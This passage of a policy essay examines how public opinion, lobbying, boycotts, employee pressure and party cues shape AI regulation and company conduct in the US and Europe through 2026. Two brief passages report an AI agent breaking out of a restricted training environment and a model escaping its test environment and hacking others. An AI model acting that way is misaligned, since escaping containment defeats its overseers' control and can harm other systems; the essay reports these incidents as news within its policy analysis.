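- **Priorities that few organizations had raised:** preventing "woke AI" in government was the main one. The plan also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds.

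Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded raised concerns about copyright, according to IAPP. The plan didn't mention copyright, though President Trump argued in a speech the day the plan came out that copyright shouldn't get in the way of AI development. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the main topics in the responses and the plan, and concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

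Companies may not have caused this match. Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI before the consultation began, so companies were asking for much of what the administration already wanted. Comparing topics also can't show whether the plan adopted a company's proposal or only discussed the same subject. But the individual comments clearly had little effect on copyright policy in the plan. Britain's respondents were just as one-sided and got a different result, probably because newspapers and members of Parliament were making the same demand.

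### Who shaped Europe's AI rules

The European Commission consulted the public before it proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, it received 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, and 160 from civil society. Private meetings were far less balanced. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Byte by Byte* (2023) that companies and trade associations had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023.

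Companies had some success in lobbying on the EU's AI Act. Time obtained documents in which OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way. However, the final law did impose duties on the developers of general-purpose models, even though France, Germany and Italy had pushed for self-regulation late in the negotiations. ChatGPT had made these models famous by then, so public attention may have helped keep these duties in the law.

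The code of practice explains how developers can meet those duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The largest developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which campaign groups criticized as privileged access. Because signing is voluntary, the drafters had to consider what companies would accept, and Meta still refused to sign. Few voters would have known about the code, and Culpepper expects business to do well in such settings. Even so, the code included safety commitments that some companies disliked.

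### Reputation and speed

Criticism can change how fast an agency acts as well as what it decides. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review new drugs. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease they treated received more media coverage and had wealthier patient groups.

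In Carpenter's account, the agency balances two risks to its reputation. People will blame it for the deaths if it approves a dangerous drug, but patients become angry if it delays approval to learn more. Media coverage and organized patients make waiting riskier, so the agency approves drugs sooner. Wealthy groups therefore had an advantage even in drug approval, where public sympathy also mattered.

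*The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2013) links news coverage of the FDA to the speed of its enforcement. An agency has reason to act faster if people accuse it of being too lenient, but to slow down if they accuse it of punishing companies on weak evidence. Both studies are observational, so regulators could have been responding to a serious disease or a dangerous product rather than to the news coverage.

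The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, may be a more recent example. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, in an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

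The investigation partly fits the reputation account. Most Americans thought the government was doing too little about AI, and the FTC already had the power to pursue unfair or deceptive practices, so it could have looked weak if it had ignored well-known safety incidents. The investigation was also a striking change from the Action Plan, which had called for a review of earlier FTC investigations to make sure they didn't "unduly burden AI innovation".

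But other explanations fit just as well. The commission may simply have seen evidence that companies misled their customers. It may also have been following the White House, since Trump had dismissed its Democratic commissioners in 2025 and the administration was facing a difficult midterm election. In that case, public opinion could have reached the FTC through the president rather than through concern for its reputation. Internal documents would help settle this, as would comparing how the FTC treated similar incidents that received different amounts of news coverage.

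### Better ways to ask the public

Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising consultations widely, providing background material that non-experts can follow, holding regular online town halls, and telling people how officials used their comments. These changes would help people who already want to take part, but the participants would still be volunteers rather than a representative sample. A government could therefore commission a representative survey alongside each consultation, using the comments to find arguments and the survey to measure how many people agree with them.

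Citizens' assemblies reduce self-selection more than open consultations do. Organizers select perhaps 100 people by lottery, adjusting the group to resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the issue and vote on recommendations, so they learn much more about it than survey respondents do. Still, many people turn down the invitation, and whoever chooses the experts can influence the outcome. After weeks of studying AI, members also no longer have the same views as the public.

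A citizens' assembly has little power unless the government commits to doing something with its advice. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 percent of voters chose to end it in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them.

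Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, note that language models might help citizens understand dense proposals and write useful comments, but that groups already skilled at commenting might benefit more. At least seven US federal agencies use AI to help analyze comments. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, point out that how a model organizes comments affects what policymakers see.

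When Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on real proposals, only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched something a human commenter had said. Most models' comments agreed most often with those of government commenters and least often with those of labor unions. Prompting the models to write as a union changed little, because they lacked information about what unions cared about in a particular rule.

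Interviewing people first might solve that problem. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, tested AI agents that interview a person and then represent them in a discussion with other agents. Another AI drafts the policy. The groups had to divide a budget among four priorities, such as different ways to protect privacy. The researchers measured how close the result was to each person's wishes:

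Similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points)

For example, if someone wants to split the money among four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group gives each 25 percent, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In the main experiment, 746 people tried three methods: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They generally preferred to take part themselves, but liked the agent better than the single AI. The agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness.

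Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that the method would represent a whole country well, because each person took part with AI-generated characters rather than other members of the public, who might have disagreed in less predictable ways. The method also created new inequalities. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state numerical demands. Agents also did better when they spoke later, and those running on Claude Opus 5 outperformed those running on four other models. A company or a well-informed citizen could learn to use these advantages, while someone who trusted the default settings would lose influence without knowing it. An official process could give everyone the same model, message limit and instructions, and randomize the speaking order.

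## How AI companies respond to public opinion

A company can respond to public opinion without waiting for a law. European supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients that were still legal, and developers have made pledges to towns that host their data centers. An AI company might likewise withdraw a product because people dislike it. But companies answer to particular groups that can withhold something they need, rather than to the public as a whole.

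| Group | What it can observe | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Prices, how the product behaves, and news stories, but rarely how the company tested a model | Subscriptions and purchases |
| Employees | Internal plans, contracts and test results, at least for their own team | Skilled work, and silence about what they know |
| Investors | Financial reports, forecasts and news | New capital, and sometimes votes for directors |
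| Lawmakers and regulators | Public disclosures, complaints, and whatever they can force a company to hand over | Permits, government contracts and freedom from new rules |

The customers, AI researchers and investors who influence AI companies don't represent the population as a whole. Customers have influence in proportion to what they spend, so one large business can matter more than thousands of people who use a free chatbot. AI researchers and big investors are both elites, one defined by expertise and the other by wealth. Even investors have limited power at Google and Meta, because the founders hold special shares that let them control shareholder votes.

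Employees have unusual leverage because so few people can do their jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few candidates did this, those companies "almost without fail" became more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this story and gives no figures, but companies competing for scarce staff would have reason to listen to candidates.

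### Restraint that heads off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why a company might limit itself when no law requires it. Citizens who want a law have to learn about the issue, organize and lobby, which takes time and money, so they will do it only if they expect the law's benefits to justify the effort. If a company voluntarily gives them part of what they want, they have less to gain from a law and are less likely to campaign for one.

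Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing, for an expected cost of 40. If voluntary limits would cost 25 and cut the chance of a law to 10 percent, the total expected cost would be 25 + 10 = 35, so the company should adopt the limits.

Now suppose the threat is only 20 percent, and the limits would still leave a 10 percent chance. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, while the limits still cost 35 in total. The company should do nothing. In general, restraint pays if

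(fall in the chance of a law) × (cost of the law) > cost of the limits

With these numbers, the limits have to reduce the chance of a law by more than 25 percentage points. A company can therefore drop its limits when the political threat fades, even if the public still wants them. Companies can also reduce the threat in other ways, such as funding super PACs or lobbying for federal preemption. If those efforts succeed, the model predicts weaker voluntary limits.

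Citizens can still gain from this arrangement. Suppose a law is worth 60 to them and winning it would take effort worth 45, leaving them 15 better off. If the company's limits already provide 20 of the 60, a law would add only 40, which is less than the effort of winning it, so they stop campaigning. They are then 20 better off instead of 15, and the company avoids the law. But if the limits provide only 5 and citizens mistake this for 20, they also stop campaigning, and are 10 worse off than if they had won the law. Whether citizens gain therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can check what the company has done.

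Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on pollution, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies reduced toxic releases when membership rose. But members may also pressure companies as customers or neighbors, so the threat of regulation may not explain all of the reduction. Innes and Sam (2008) list other possible motives, including avoiding liability, deterring boycotts, and encouraging stricter standards that would hurt competitors more.

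The simple example also has only one company. In an industry with several, a company's voluntary limits restrict only that company, but all of them benefit from the smaller threat of regulation. Each may prefer to let its competitors limit themselves, which is one reason for companies to make commitments jointly.

### Do boycotts and protests work?

Boycotts sometimes win concessions, but usually not by hurting sales. King (2008) studied American corporate boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that they were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation and sales had already suffered. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Toyota, for example, withdrew an advertisement that civil rights campaigners considered racist and announced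 a 35 percent increase in its minority-spending budget.

That success rate applies to boycotts prominent enough for researchers to find. Most calls for a boycott probably get no coverage and no response. A concession may also be much smaller than campaigners wanted. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that people keep buying out of habit and that boycotters often weren't customers to begin with. Companies might do better to "wait it out" now that controversies pass so quickly.

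Protests can also affect investors. Earlier research that King draws on examined 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. Share prices fell about 1 percent more than expected around the time of a protest. The fall was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when *The New York Times* gave it more space. But the 1 percent figure covers 26 days, 20 of them before the protest, and it shrinks to 0.4 percent without the cases that had other major company news. Protests may also follow bad news that investors already know about.

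Companies often respond to a boycott with publicity. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts and found that the targets made more "prosocial claims" afterward, which are public statements about their good works, such as charity or environmental work. The increase was larger when the boycott got more media attention. Such statements can improve a company's image without addressing the complaint. In 1990, Burger King responded to a boycott over the television shows it sponsored with newspaper advertisements supporting "traditional American values on television."

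The study doesn't compare these claims with what companies did, so it can't show how many were empty. Its findings and the estimate that perhaps a quarter of prominent boycotts win concessions suggest that companies change their messaging more readily than their conduct. King's research brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013) also concludes that companies can easily weaken what voluntary campaigns achieve, and that campaigns work better jointly with government.

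### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. A campaign called QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety (Euronews, 2026) and urged people to stop using ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026).

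The boycott was small compared with ChatGPT's user base. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* counts 2.5 million people, about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. Even that count combined pledges with social media shares and app data, and people could sign up on the campaign's website without canceling a subscription. App Store rankings reflect recent downloads, not total users, and some people may have downloaded Claude only because President Trump had just attacked Anthropic.

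OpenAI still responded within days. According to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*, CEO Sam Altman called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company was renegotiating it to explicitly bar domestic surveillance. But OpenAI kept the contract. The change may also have been modest, because the Pentagon had already accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

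The case fits King's finding that publicity matters more than lost sales. But OpenAI could also have been worried about its own staff, or about losing recruits to Anthropic. Without internal documents, we can't separate these motives.

### Google and Project Maven

Employee protests had more effect at Google in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. After news of the work spread inside and outside the company, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter opposing it, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

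Google left Maven, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed from its principles the pledge on weapons and surveillance it had made less than seven years earlier, arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition.

Public opinion probably played only a small part in Google's original decision. Its staff noticed the contract before most voters had heard of it, and the company needed to recruit AI researchers who had many other offers. The contract was also small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although internal emails suggested it could grow much larger. By contrast, after sit-ins in 2024 over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google kept the contract and fired about 50 employees. Employees' leverage evidently depends on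 how much a company would give up and how easily it can replace them.

### Police facial recognition

Public attention was much greater in June 2020, when millions of Americans protested after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Within a few days, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a national law.

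Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft applied its restriction to newer AI services in 2024. In 2023, however, IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included facial recognition, and said the work was consistent with its earlier commitment.

The protests best explain the timing, since three competitors are unlikely to have changed course in the same week by chance. But researchers had already shown that some of these systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and civil liberties groups and some employees had been pressing Amazon to stop police sales for about two years. San Francisco had banned its own police from using the technology in 2019. The protests may have led companies to make decisions they were already considering.

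The companies also gave up little, since police sales were a tiny part of their business. Specialist suppliers kept selling to the police. Amazon said it hoped its pause would give Congress time to write rules, but five years later Congress had not passed a general law on police facial recognition.

### Chatbots for minors

Lawsuits and legislation have been more important in restricting children's use of chatbots. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In 2024 a Florida mother sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Other families later sued as well. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into several companies' chatbots, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. On October 28, two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI announced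 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. Meta changed its rules after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. In January 2026, Meta also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. A trial over child safety on Meta's platforms was due to begin in New Mexico shortly afterward.

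The self-regulation model fits these cases well. A ban had supporters in both parties, and the limits cost the companies fairly little. Character.AI, for example, said minors made up less than 10 percent of its users. But the companies also faced large payments to families, which would have given them reason to act even if no legislature had been interested. Public sympathy for the families could have affected the companies through juries as well as politicians. Executives may also have acted because the deaths horrified them.

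Companies can announce an age limit more easily than they can enforce one, because teenagers can lie about their age. To judge these measures, researchers would need to know how many minors still have the conversations companies said they would stop.

### Investors and the midterm result

Investors have a financial reason to care about public opinion even if they don't share it. On November 5, 2026, two days after the US midterms, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its recent high (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), investors worried that the Democrats' victory could slow the building of AI infrastructure. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent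 of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028.

The election wasn't the only cause of the fall in share prices. Reuters also cites concerns about financing and the returns on AI spending, and *The AI Selloff Meets Election Day* (Remsburg, 2026) notes that AI shares had been falling before the vote. The timing is also odd. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that shares rose after the election and then plunged on fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centers. Investors may have taken a day to consider what the governors would do, or journalists may have chosen the most obvious of several causes.

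When public opposition lowers a company's share price, the company has a reason to respond before any new law takes effect. It could try to improve its reputation, or spend more to defeat the politicians who worry its investors.

### Proposals to slow down

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to control the pace of AI development. Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessment, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also limit the overall pace of development and how fast AI models can build better models. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model reliably act as intended). It also planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

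In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that companies be required to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did report that it temporarily stopped training and testing its own strongest models when an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment in September.

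The proposals came less than four weeks after the midterms, when calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington, but at least part of the idea predated the election. Amodei had called for slower progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing as one reason AI's much faster progress since about the summer. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The signers of that statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their bosses.

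Anthropic and OpenAI may have been responding to technical dangers that worried their own experts, to a public that thought AI was moving too fast, or to the prospect of a Democratic Congress. Commercial motives are possible too. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and a law on pacing would also slow its competitors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. This suggests that a short delay didn't alarm investors, though one day's rise is weak evidence.

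Critics doubted that Anthropic's actions would make much difference. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called them a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. Forecasters at Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

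### Two readings of voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment can look like a response to the public or like a way to weaken binding rules. Character.AI restricted minors faster than Congress could have, and a company can adjust its own rules when it learns something new. But lawmakers may decide that the problem no longer needs their attention, while the company keeps the power to define the commitment, judge its own compliance and abandon it later, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

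In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a company restrains itself because the public might win a law, and it does just enough to make the law not worth fighting for. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, adds that a government may use a weak voluntary agreement because political opposition has already made a stronger policy impossible. The White House accord of September 2026 may have reduced the demand for a law, as in the first account, or it may have been the most that this administration would accept, as in the second.

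The accord at least requires outside auditors, which makes it easier to check than a general promise. A company's position on binding rules is also evidence of its motives. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. A company that only wanted to prevent regulation would be unlikely to ask for stricter rules than its own, though a company might also ask for them to restrain its competitors. Supporting a law in an essay also carries little risk until Congress has a bill that could pass.

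Voluntary commitments can also make a law easier to pass. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the next year California required the largest developers to do so. Companies had less reason to fight a requirement they had already accepted. But California's lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits, which few companies had adopted, so existing industry practice may also have limited what lawmakers could require.

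## How leaders, companies and the media shape opinion about AI

The responsiveness equation takes people's preferences as given, but leaders may have helped to create them. A second equation shows how much this matters:

Preferences = γ + δ × Leaders' position + error

Here δ is how far opinion moves, on average, when the leaders' position moves by one unit, and γ is the part of opinion that doesn't depend on leaders. A one-unit change in the leaders' position then changes policy by β × δ, even if the leaders never lobby anyone. Suppose β is 1 and δ is 0.8. A researcher who compares opinion with policy will find that the government follows its citizens exactly, even though leaders who change their minds get 80 percent of the policy change they want. If δ is 0.05, the same β is much better evidence of public control.

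*Polarization by Design* (2025) models a leader who can spend resources to change people's minds. In the long run, this leader does best when the public is almost evenly split, because persuading a small share of people can then produce a majority for either side. If 80 percent of people oppose a policy, the leader has to win over about 30 percent of the public, but if 52 percent oppose it, about 2 percent is enough. The model implies that a lopsided opinion, such as most Americans' wish for more AI regulation, would take a lot of persuasion to overturn, but it doesn't show that real leaders behave as it describes.

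### Do voters follow politicians?

In *Follow the Leader?*, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same voters repeatedly. He found that voters rarely switch to the politician who agrees with them, even when an issue becomes prominent. More often, they choose a politician first and then adopt their views. But politicians usually argue for a position when they announce it, so the arguments may have persuaded these voters.

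Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, separated the two by working with eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state. They identified each legislator's four least popular positions, on subjects such as marijuana and driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants, and surveyed constituents about them. The legislators then sent constituents letters on official letterhead, which the researchers had randomly assigned. Any letter that took a position was about an issue on which the recipient disagreed with the legislator or had no opinion. About a week later, interviewers phoned the constituents for what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

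In the first study, one legislator wrote to about half of 1,146 voters. Those sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator's position than those who were not. Just over half of the voters sent a letter remembered getting mail from the legislator, compared with 20 percent of the others, so the effect on people who read the letter was probably larger.

The other seven legislators sent three kinds of letter: one with no position, one with a position and hardly any justification, and one with a position and detailed arguments. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the letter with hardly any justification moved voters 0.039 toward the legislator's position. The letter with detailed arguments moved them 0.022, which could be due to chance. Voters seem to have deferred to their legislator's judgment, though some may just not have read the arguments. Legislators'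 approval ratings didn't fall among voters who had disagreed with them.

These experiments suggest that a politician could probably take an unpopular position on AI without losing much support, at least if nobody objects. No opponent wrote back in the experiments, and the researchers re-interviewed only 33 to 41 percent of the voters. The effect of a single letter was also small.

Party cues may be weaker in real news than in the laboratory. PoliSciData summarizes a study that took 70 news articles about political proposals and removed any mention of the parties' positions from one version of each. Among 12,177 Americans, the party cues had mostly modest effects, smaller than in many earlier experiments with simplified cues. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that cues have less influence on people who know what a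 policy does, but that thinking harder does not by itself reduce their influence. Few people know what is in an AI bill, so party cues could matter more for AI than for familiar issues.

Voters also give less weight to a political position if they think somebody paid for it. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that people followed their party much less when they learned that it had adopted its position because of lobbyists and donors. AI companies that win a politician's support by funding campaigns may therefore make that politician less persuasive if voters learn about the money.

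### Experiments with messages about AI

The largest of these experiments on AI took place just before the 2024 US election. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician. The optimistic one promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Among the rest, who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition.

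The table shows how far each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they paid far more attention than most voters pay to a speech. But the pessimistic statement still did not make them more willing to sign. The statements mostly affected people who had started with the opposite view, so opinions moved closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had avoided the subject. Data centers have since become an AI issue that American candidates want to campaign on.

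The researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. With about 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed a lasting effect of 3 or 4 points, but probably not the full 6.7 points.

Optimistic messages can shift opinion on narrower subjects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled technology. None of these experiments used a real company's advertising, so they don't measure how well the industry's own campaigns work.

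*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harm AI already does. The study tested some critics' worry that warnings about human extinction distract people from current harms. Legislatures and funders might still be distracted, because their time and money are limited.

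### Who can make people worry?

Executives' warnings about AI don't persuade everyone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which participants used a dial to react to scripts as they heard them. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead cited a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. This script was much more persuasive, and most participants had never heard of the incident.

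Focus groups are small, and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The firm also found that a script promising great gains in health, food production and the economy did badly with participants.

Safety campaigners can have a large effect on an audience that chooses to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs. The survey had no comparison group or later follow-up, and most voters would never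 attend such an event. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after they were given articles about safety, but the change could have been chance.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with prominent people's statements about AI, without naming the speakers. They conducted the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must exercise moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man." Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed. However, the pope's statement is hard to object to, and hiding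 the names removes whatever influence the speakers have.

The effect of news coverage is harder to study because people choose what they read. Culpepper and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning articles at random, but nobody controls everyday news coverage. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who viewed AI favorably rose from 42 percent in September to 46 percent in early October, while the share who viewed it unfavorably fell from 51 to 45 percent. Americans were hearing both good and bad news about AI at the time. The news may have caused the shift, or it may be partly due to chance.

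### The race with China

American leaders of both parties describe AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing where Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both talked about beating China, and Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that this account is partly based on misconceptions about China's plans. The article accepts that some people who promote the account are sincere, but says others want government contracts or looser rules.

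Much of the public accepts the White House's view of AI as a race. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also concludes that the public broadly shares this view.

But people don't necessarily draw the industry's conclusion. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters who were made to choose preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Policymakers in Washington seem to have been persuaded more than voters by the framing of AI as a race with China. If so, a legislature that rejects a popular AI law because of China is following an elite framing rather than public opinion.

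### Are attitudes dividing by party?

Democrats and Republicans in the United States now disagree more about AI itself than about whether to regulate it. The table combines figures from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Fox News and Axios (2026).

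| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Worried about losing work to AI (employed people) | 50% | 32% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Own opinion of AI has improved in the past year | 35% | 44% | Axios |
| Protecting the public interest should come first | 83% | 77% | Fox News |

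The partisan gap in views of AI companies is fairly new. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured Republicans. But younger people lean left and worry more about entry-level jobs, which could produce a similar gap without any cue from a leader. Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration, had a gap of only 1 point. We would expect this if Republicans were warming to companies on good terms with Trump, but one company is weak evidence.

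Attitudes toward AI line up with party in Canada too, according to Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026). It describes a survey by Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. But across the seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. In Germany, Cremaschi and colleagues concluded that people judged the rules themselves instead of simply following partisan cues. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that reining in the power of technology billionaires was one frame that appealed to both Green and Reform voters.

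Republican voters haven't followed their leaders on preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) found that 44 percent of Trump voters opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws and 23 percent supported it. But a third were unsure, and Republican governors opposed the ban, so Trump voters could find Republican leaders on either side. An experiment that told a random half of Republicans Trump's position on an AI bill would measure his influence more directly than any of these polls.

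### Where does public concern come from?

Some people think the public's alarm about AI was manufactured by groups that benefit from it. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it. Critics on the left more often say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the investment and prompted the fears.

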